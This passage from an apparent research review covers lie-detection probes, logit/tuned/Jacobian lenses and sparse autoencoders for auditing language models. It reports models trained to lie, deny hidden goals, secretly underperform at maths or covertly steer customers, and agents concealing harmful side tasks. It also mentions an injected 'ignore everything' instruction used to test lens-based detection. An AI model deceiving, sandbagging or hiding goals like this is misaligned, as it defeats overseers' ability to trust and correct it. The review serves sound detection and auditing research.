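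Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a much smaller gap in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, and a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones. This gap is hard to compare with the larger one because Luikham did not pair each lie with an honest reply to the same scenario, so a probe might gain some of its score by recognising scenarios that invite lying.

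The transfer was also much worse when the probe had to classify the type of lie. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 92% and 77% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

Luikham also tested whether the directions behind these distinctions affect the model's behaviour. Pushing the activations away from deception turned up to 97% of fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for pushes in random directions. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe at that token could hardly detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604).

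Models can also learn to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep a secret and deny it when asked. One set of models learned that the user was female and used feminine verb forms when translating the user's words into French, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. The instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

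Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the thresholds the team had set on ordinary conversations no longer suited the scores. To see what caused the drop, the team also prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on that version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The instruction-pair probe stayed at chance, so it apparently never worked on this kind of lie.

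### Who decides what counts as a lie?

All of these scores depend on the labels. Smith and colleagues give three arguments that researchers have no examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence.

A model may deceive by reflex, much as an opossum that plays dead misleads predators without thinking about what they believe. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the other player will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably closer to the opossum. To tell which kind of deception a model is engaged in, researchers would have to vary what the audience seems to know and see whether the model changes its replies to match.

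The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which a secret service agent has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its ramrod-straight posture, then assured the President that all was well. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have treated the prompt as fiction. When asked directly, newer models rated most MASK prompts as unlikely to occur in real use.

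The third possibility is that the prompt has changed what the model believes, so "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after a user told it to stop role-playing. By contrast, the same request almost always made it drop a MASK character.

Common labelling rules don't account for these possibilities. Liars' Bench, from which Moustafa and colleagues took their test sets, is an example. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark labels a reply a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same between prompts. Liars' Bench also has plainer errors. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check its set of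 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, the checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

Better verification is circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Any verified test set will therefore contain only lies that some method can catch. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies where the secret appeared in the model's written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning did better than any probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but they acknowledge that their selection favoured the language model.

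A probe's training set and test set can share the same assumptions about what counts as deception. If both include instructed role-play, a high score shows that the probe has learned the researchers' definition, but not that it would catch a model with a plan of its own. Smith and colleagues allow that detectors trained on simple cases may generalise, but they complain that nobody can test this at present.

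They also consider several ways around the problem. Detecting known falsehoods removes the need to judge intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Researchers who train a belief into a model have to check that the training worked. Agents are more promising, because an agent that takes an action and then denies it is firmer evidence of deception than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But apparent deception in realistic tasks often has other possible explanations, such as a habit that training happened to reward.

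### Narrower probes and broader data

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it, rather than seek a universal detector. Across ten datasets, probes trained with the standard instruction pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and those trained with the best all-round pair averaged 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The biggest gain was on MASK questions where the model is under pressure to deny a known fact. For these, an instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

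Those last averages are optimistic because the team chose each pair after seeing the test results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching can also work when it is done in advance. Still, an AUROC of 0.697 is weak for an alarm, and a matched probe helps little against a kind of deception that nobody anticipated.

The opposite response is to train on as many kinds of falsehood as possible. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several researchers behind the detector that missed unprompted lies, assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, including deception games, lies under pressure and false reports about what a tool had returned. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge shows that the statement is false, so the labels require no guess about a particular model's beliefs. The strongest probes read many tokens and several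 layers at once.

Researchers tested the probes on agents that had been given a harmful side task to hide from the user. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions. Performance kept rising with more training data, up to the full training set. These results are good evidence that varied data helps, but the agents had been instructed to deceive.

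Another of their tests comes closer to spontaneous lying. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects without being told to in the prompt. On all but the smallest model tested, every type of probe separated these statements from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the team kept only answers that a judge model rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, so the test excluded half-truths, which the earlier detector had missed.

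The hardest test used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on one that secretly underperforms at maths. The probes may not be essential here, because asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", worked about as well. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probes.

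For the maths model, Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label is wrong because the model doesn't believe it has the goal when asked. They support this with further experiments, in which the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They may be right, but it is hard to prove a lie detector wrong, because researchers can blame either the probe or the label when the two disagree.

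A more worrying case is a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials that it had this goal, with false alarms on 2% of honest replies. When the prompt described a free user, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. The model may not "believe" that it has the goal in that setting, in which case the probe is working correctly. But an auditor who tested the model as a free user would still be reassured about a model that misleads business customers.

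For this reason, several teams recommend probes only as one source of evidence. Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors could help auditors decide where to look, but consider confident claims about what a model believes far out of reach. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends pairing its detector with other checks. Those checks should fail in different circumstances than the detector does. Asking the model whether it told the truth may add little to a probe if both depend on what the model believes at that moment. A record of what the model did for business customers may add more, because it does not depend on those beliefs.

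## Does a tuned lens show what a layer holds or what the lens has learned?

Deception probes depend on labels that researchers struggle to get right. Lenses, which turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens, avoid this problem because they use the model's own output step instead of labels.

### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model rescales the activation and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since each layer adds to the activation it receives, we can write the scores in terms of the activation h at any earlier layer:

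model's scores = W · norm(h + everything the later layers add)

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out what the later layers add:

logit lens scores = W · norm(h)

This formula has no trained parameters, so the lens can't have learned anything about the later layers. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that while it works reasonably well on GPT-2, it often fails on other models of that period. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current input token.

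One reason is that the later layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation. The model comes to rely on that constant, and leaving it out shifts every reading in the same direction. A model may also represent the same information along different directions in different layers, while the output matrix fits only the last layer's directions.

Belrose and colleagues measured the constant shift, which they call bias. They averaged the probability that each token received over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model. The two sets of averages should match, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

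KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens of p × log₂(p / q)

Suppose there are only two tokens. The model gives each an average probability of 0.5, and the lens gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(2) + 0.5 × log₂(0.667), or about 0.21 bits. The logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B had a divergence of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times as large, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

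With a bias this large, the successive readings can't be the record of a rational belief updating on evidence, because someone who knew which words the lens underrates could bet on them and win on average.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the activation before applying the output step:

tuned lens scores = W · norm(Ah + b)

The constants in b represent what the later layers add on average, and the table of weights A translates one layer's directions into those of the last layer. A map made of weights plus constants is called affine. Training starts with the logit lens and adjusts each layer's A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the model's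 at every depth.

Training rewards a tuned lens for learning what later layers compute, because the lens receives an earlier layer's output and has to match the last layer's prediction. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that training on the model's own predictions, rather than on correct answers, doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. That is true of the model as a whole, but not of the single layer the lens reads.

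### An addition that has not happened yet

A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first two hold x = 3 and y = −1, and the third is 0. A later layer adds x and y and writes the sum into the third place, which gives (3, −1, 2). The output matrix uses only the third number, which is the score for "positive", while its negative is the score for "negative". The model's final scores are therefore 2 and −2, and it gives "positive" a probability of 0.98. (The example ignores rescaling.)

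At the earlier layer, the logit lens finds a 0 in the third place and gives each word a probability of 0.5. This is a fair description, because the model hasn't worked out the answer yet. The tuned lens can match the model's final prediction perfectly if b is zero and A has these rows:

(1, 0, 0)
(0, 1, 0)
(1, 1, 1)

Multiplying (3, −1, 0) by A gives (3, −1, 2), so the lens assigns "positive" a probability of 0.98 before the model has added anything. This correctly shows that "positive" can be decoded from the activation. It doesn't show that the model has already reached "positive" at this layer, because the lens did the addition.

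An affine map can't reproduce every later computation. If a later layer multiplied x by y, no affine map would always give the right sign for the product. The lens could still learn a regularity in its training texts. If x were positive in 90% of them, the sign of y alone would match the sign of the product 90% of the time.

### Does the lens rely on what the model relies on?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same parts of an activation as the model does. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction that most influences the lens's prediction. It measures a direction's influence by replacing the activation's component along it with the average value and recording how much the prediction changes. It repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. The researchers then erased each direction they had found from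 the model's activations and measured the change in the model's output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from an unrelated text. The lens's predictions and the model's tended to shift in similar ways, especially in later layers, and the match was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

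These tests can detect when a lens relies on a coincidence. Suppose a later layer copies the answer from an earlier token, and a fourth number in the activation, z, merely tends to be high when that answer is "positive". A tuned lens would learn to use z. Causal basis extraction would show that erasing z changes the lens's reading but not the model's output.

But the addition example would pass both tests perfectly. If we replace x with 0, both the lens and the model switch to "negative". The lens combines the same information in the same way as the model, but at an earlier layer. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model has reached the lens's answer by that layer.

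This distinction doesn't matter for some purposes, such as detecting prompt injections. Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to catch an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded how Pythia 12B's predictions developed across layers on normal prompts, then flagged prompts on which the pattern looked unusual. The AUROC was at or near 1 on five of nine tasks. But a baseline that used no lens, and measured how unusual the activations were in a middle layer, did worse on only one task and better on two.

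### Letting the model finish its own work

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) built a lens that makes more use of the model itself. Their optimal constant attention (OCA) lens runs an activation through the model's remaining layers but replaces the output of each later attention layer with a constant. They trained these constants to keep the result as close as possible to the model's real prediction. The later MLP layers work as usual, but no more information can arrive from other tokens.

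On GPT-2-XL, the OCA lens matched the final prediction much better than the tuned lens. The OCA lens's loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer. It also scored higher at every layer on versions of Belrose and colleagues' two causal tests. Li and Janson warn that a tuned lens may use directions that merely predict what later layers will bring in from other tokens, as with z above.

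In the addition example, the OCA lens would still give "positive" if the addition happened in an MLP layer, because the lens runs that layer. Its output shows that the activation contains enough for the model to finish the computation without using information from other tokens, but not how much of the computation the model has already done.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a different question. They ask what a model would become more likely to output if an activation changed slightly. The answer comes from the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each number in the final activation changes when a researcher nudges each number in the intermediate one. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so they average it:

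J = average of (change in the final activation at position t′ ÷ change in this layer's activation at position t)

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on what the model will say later as well as on the next token. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then applies the output step:

J-lens scores = W · norm(Jh)

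If J leaves the activation unchanged, this is the logit lens. Researchers estimate J from data, but they don't train it to match a prediction.

On a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", the J-lens shows "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" at similar depths, but only word fragments in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. "Mars" also appears in its readings, but lower on the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens is "too good at its job" because it infers what kind of word is coming and from then on shows the most likely word of that kind.

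They chose those examples to illustrate the point, so their larger comparison is better evidence. It uses six sets of prompts on which the model should compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, and the tuned lens did worst overall. On two of the sets, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts, but the next token in those sets was a full stop or a line break, which is what a lens trained to predict the next token should show.

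The team also tested whether the model uses the directions each lens assigns to these concepts. On questions that require several steps, erasing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the final answer to match substantially more often with the J-lens. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse at this than even the logit lens through most of the network.

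In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix A has almost no effect. The lens's entire advantage over the logit lens there comes from the constants in b, which are the same for every input. In these layers, then, the lens improves its score by learning which tokens are common, which gives no information about the particular activation.

### How different is the J-lens really?

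The J-lens would make the same error in the addition example. A small change in x or y changes the final sum by the same amount, so the Jacobian is identical to the tuned lens's A, and the J-lens also gives "positive" too early. But it does avoid the error with z. Changing z doesn't affect the answer, so the J-lens gives z no weight, however well z predicts the answer.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens is closely related to ordinary regression. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the final activation, averaged over the current and later positions. With other distributions, the two can differ. Suppose the later layers turn a one-dimensional activation h into h³, so the Jacobian is 3h². If h follows a standard Gaussian, the average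 Jacobian and the slope of the best line are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average Jacobian is still 3, but the best line has a slope of 1 because h³ equals h.

In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curved functions and from non-Gaussian activations were both smaller in layers closer to the output. This may explain why J-lens readings are mostly noise in early layers. The result also weakens any sharp contrast between a "causal" J-lens and a "correlational" tuned lens. But the theorem treats the final activation as a function of a single earlier one. In a real model, the final activation also depends on other tokens, so the two approaches can differ, as they do with z.

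Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's total size. They averaged over only the strongest pairs and counted the places, across layers and tokens, where a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten. Keeping the strongest 10% or 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to about 22, while keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. The readings therefore depend on how the average is taken, and there is no obvious right way to take it.

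Attempts to reproduce the J-lens on other models have had mixed results. On GPT-2 small, it ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and on GPT-2 medium at 22 of 23. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens is poor at next-token prediction. The J-lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which is harder to explain because it averages over later positions. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average greatly improved its early-layer rankings, but the logit lens still did better. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, so the main claim remains untested on these models. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have the kind of structure they describe.

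A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, which averaged over only 25 texts, reproduced several of the original findings. On some prompts, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer. This may be because the directions for the two concepts overlap. Replacing "France" would then also partly replace "Paris", and the answer could change without the model reasoning from one to the other. An outside review that described this replication rates the J-lens as a good source of hypotheses, but less useful for confirming them until someone has measured how often it is wrong.

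### When tuning adds little

The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens has made almost no difference in some recent work. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines when models settle on an answer while writing out their reasoning. It counts a model as committed once the logit lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. A tuned lens agreed at least 99.2% of the time in checks on four combinations of model and benchmark. Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words, agreed on only about 75% of steps.

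The two lenses share an output matrix, so their agreement is only weak evidence that their readings are right. But it does suggest that the trained map contributed very little to those readings. The logit lens can't have learned to do the later layers' work, so a tuned lens that agrees with it almost everywhere probably isn't doing much of that work on this task either.

Tuning also failed to help in a study of models that process images. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) applied each lens to the activations at image patches and had GPT-5 judge whether the resulting words fitted the picture. The logit lens gave fitting words for 24% of patches on average across 15 models, and a tuned lens did not improve on it. Their own method, which compares each activation with stored activations of words from about three million captions, reached 68%.

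In one image containing written text, the caption method gave "couch" for a patch where the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word but a poor description of the patch. A tuned lens has the same problem, since its training target is also the next token. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the models use what their method finds, so the higher percentage shows that its words describe the pictures better, but not that they describe the models' computation.

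### Choosing a lens

Each lens answers a different question, and only the logit lens gives no answer too early in the addition example.

| Lens | Question it can answer | Reading of (3, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Is the prediction already in the form that the output step uses? | Undecided |
| Tuned lens | How well can an affine map predict the model's next token from this activation? | "Positive" |
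| OCA lens | Could the model's remaining MLP layers finish the prediction without more information from other tokens? | "Positive", if an MLP layer does the addition |
| J-lens | Which tokens does this activation tend to make more likely, now or later, across many contexts? | "Positive" |

When a logit lens shows no clear answer, the layer may still hold one in a form that the output matrix doesn't fit. To find out whether the model has already done the addition, a researcher could erase x and y and let the model continue. Erasing them before the addition leaves (0, 0, 0) and loses the answer, while erasing them afterwards leaves (0, 0, 2) and preserves it. In a real model, the researcher would need to know where the inputs to the calculation are, and the model may hold copies of them elsewhere.

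A concept's absence from a reading is also weak evidence that the layer doesn't hold it. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage written in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens readings. The word appeared only when they asked Claude to say when the events took place, though the model had used the information both times. The few concepts that the J-lens picks out at any moment also account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

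For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring a model with the J-lens would be enough to catch misaligned behaviour. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might never appear in the readings. All four lenses can also show only tokens from the model's vocabulary. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If a lens shows only "photo", a researcher can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism, photography or something else.

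## Do sparse autoencoders find a model's features or invent them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own set of features, so it isn't limited to the tokens in a model's vocabulary, as a lens is. Those features may match concepts that the model represents, or they may just be a convenient way to compress its activations, in which case they would look meaningful even if the model had learned nothing.

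### Training an SAE

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model gives each concept its own direction and can therefore represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. Because there are so many directions, they have to overlap slightly, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once. On this view, an activation is the sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength, and an SAE is meant to recover the directions and strengths.

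The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation h from those strengths:

strengths z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

rebuilt activation = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, which switches those features off. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the usual recipe keeps its length at 1. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, averaged over many activations, as:

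loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards sparsity, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between them. An optimiser trains the encoder and decoder together and leaves the target model unchanged. SAEs usually have many more features than there are numbers in the activations. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model whose activations are 2,304 numbers long.

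Many newer designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit on average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest small sets of features inside larger ones, and each set must reconstruct the activation on its own. None of these training objectives depends on what the model later does with the activation, so an SAE can lower its loss with features that the model never uses.

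### Naming the features

A trained SAE contains tens of thousands of unnamed features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 texts on which a feature was most active and asked it to describe what they had in common. They then gave the description to another copy of GPT-4o mini, along with 100 new texts. The feature was active at varying strengths on 50 of these and inactive on the other 50, which were chosen at random. The label's score is the share of texts for which the second copy correctly predicted whether the feature was active, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

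A poor label can still get a high score. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and its label is right for 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. In a collection of 100,000 texts, the label would fit 90 of the 100 active texts, but also 9,990 inactive ones. The label scores 0.9, yet the feature is active on fewer than 1% of the texts that fit it.

The procedure is also bad at catching a feature that is inactive where its label says it should be active. The labelling model sees only the strongest examples, and 50 random texts are unlikely to include the ones the feature misses. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) warned that researchers mostly studied the strongest examples, and that those who measured accuracy often checked only whether the label fitted the texts that activated the feature, without looking for texts it missed.

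### SAEs trained on random networks

If label scores measure what a model has learned, they should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random network. The first had the weights from before training. The second had every weight replaced with noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third kept the trained embeddings, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, and randomised everything else.

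They also included a control in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice. For each SAE, they had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 randomly chosen features. In the main scoring test, known as fuzzing, a language model judges whether the tokens highlighted in a text fit the label.

On Pythia 6.9B, label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. Labels can therefore fail when the input has no consistent structure, but they can score well without a trained model. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models such as Pythia 70M, and earlier work on one-layer networks had found that label scores did separate the two.

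As with probes, the activations of a random network still contain its input, including any sparse structure. Suppose each input is Dz, where z is a short list of active concepts with their strengths and D contains the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same concepts are active at the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, small random networks preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. On this account, the SAE finds something real about the text that the model has merely passed along.

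The features from random networks tend to be simple. One was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to people, simulators or running shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as a feature for nouns that name people or entities with authority over something. The feature picked out a consistent string of letters, and the labelling model made up the meaning. In the trained model, one feature was active on "Development" in texts about economic development, and its label described economic growth and business.

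Heap and colleagues tried to measure this difference using entropy, which is higher here when a feature is active across many different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is not enough on its own, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and a good label score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and a single description could predict when they would respond.

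This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs find only word statistics, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that. They report averages, which can hide a minority of abstract features, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But an auditor who wants to attribute a feature to training needs to know that it wouldn't also appear in a copy of the model with random weights, and a label score doesn't show that.

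### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the target model trained and making parts of the SAE random. They built three versions:

- The **frozen decoder** has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active and how strongly.
- The **frozen encoder** has random encoder weights, which largely settle when each feature is active. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder's directions.
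- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and can change them only a little. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The encoder trains normally.

In the main comparison, the partly random versions scored about as well as fully trained SAEs, which looks damaging for SAEs. On label quality, they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. This test picks the single SAE feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measures how accurately a probe can classify the texts using that feature alone. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris", for example, with those for "Tokyo". If the edit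 succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

But these figures don't all come from the same random version. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
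| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. The frozen encoder trailed on all three measures, and only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. The frozen decoder in the table still contained some information about the model, because its random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. It scored 0.669 on probing when the directions were drawn uniformly instead.

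The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so training could give a feature a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any concept. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but 0.6 may be enough for an edit. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of only about 0.31, the editing score fell slightly, from 0.728 to 0.681.

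Across two models and three layers, with three training runs for each version, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on FVE, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training usually helps, but less than we would expect if these tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs' size explains much of the probing result, because some of their tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

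An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE collapsed, with an FVE of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A near-tie on that model is therefore due more to the test's weakness than to any similarity between the SAEs.

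### When the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions. Each activation was 100 numbers long and combined about 20 of those directions. They chose settings that favored the SAEs, including exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

In the more realistic version, some directions were active thousands of times more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

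An SAE can miss so many features and still rebuild activations fairly well partly because some features are much more common than others. In the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE that learns these and approximates the rest with mixtures will get a decent FVE. This is a problem for an auditor, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a concept that rarely comes up.

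Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on how many latents it can use for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage didn't clearly carry over to real models, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to fully trained ones.

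### Why sparsity can distort a concept

Even an SAE that rebuilds activations perfectly can divide up concepts in a misleading way. Chanin and colleagues identified a common form of this, which they call feature absorption. It arises when one concept always comes with a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

Suppose the feature "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the feature "short" has the direction (0, 1), so both have length 1 and they are at right angles. If we ignore all other features, the word "snake" gives the activation (1, 0), and the word "short", which has both features, gives (1, 1).

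An SAE that matched these concepts would use both features for "short", each with a strength of 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. But the SAE can give its second feature the merged direction (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1. That feature alone then rebuilds "short", because 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), and the penalty falls to 1.41. The rebuilding is perfect either way, so the merge gives a lower loss. (Chanin and colleagues' proof lets the merged direction grow longer, in which case the penalty falls to 1.) Training a TopK SAE favours the merge for a similar reason, since the merge uses one of its k places instead of two.

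The merge works only if the general feature switches off on "short". Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this, giving 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1 for "snake" and 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for "short". The feature is now active on "snake" and other words starting with S, but not on "short". Its direction is exactly right, and its top examples would not show the exception.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. When they asked the model for the word's first letter and switched off features one at a time, the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model answered correctly. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. So the model was still using the first-letter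 information, but the SAE had included it in the "short" feature.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes over. In toy experiments, the general feature often became weaker instead of turning off. When the specific concept came with the general one 95% of the time, the general feature's strength fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

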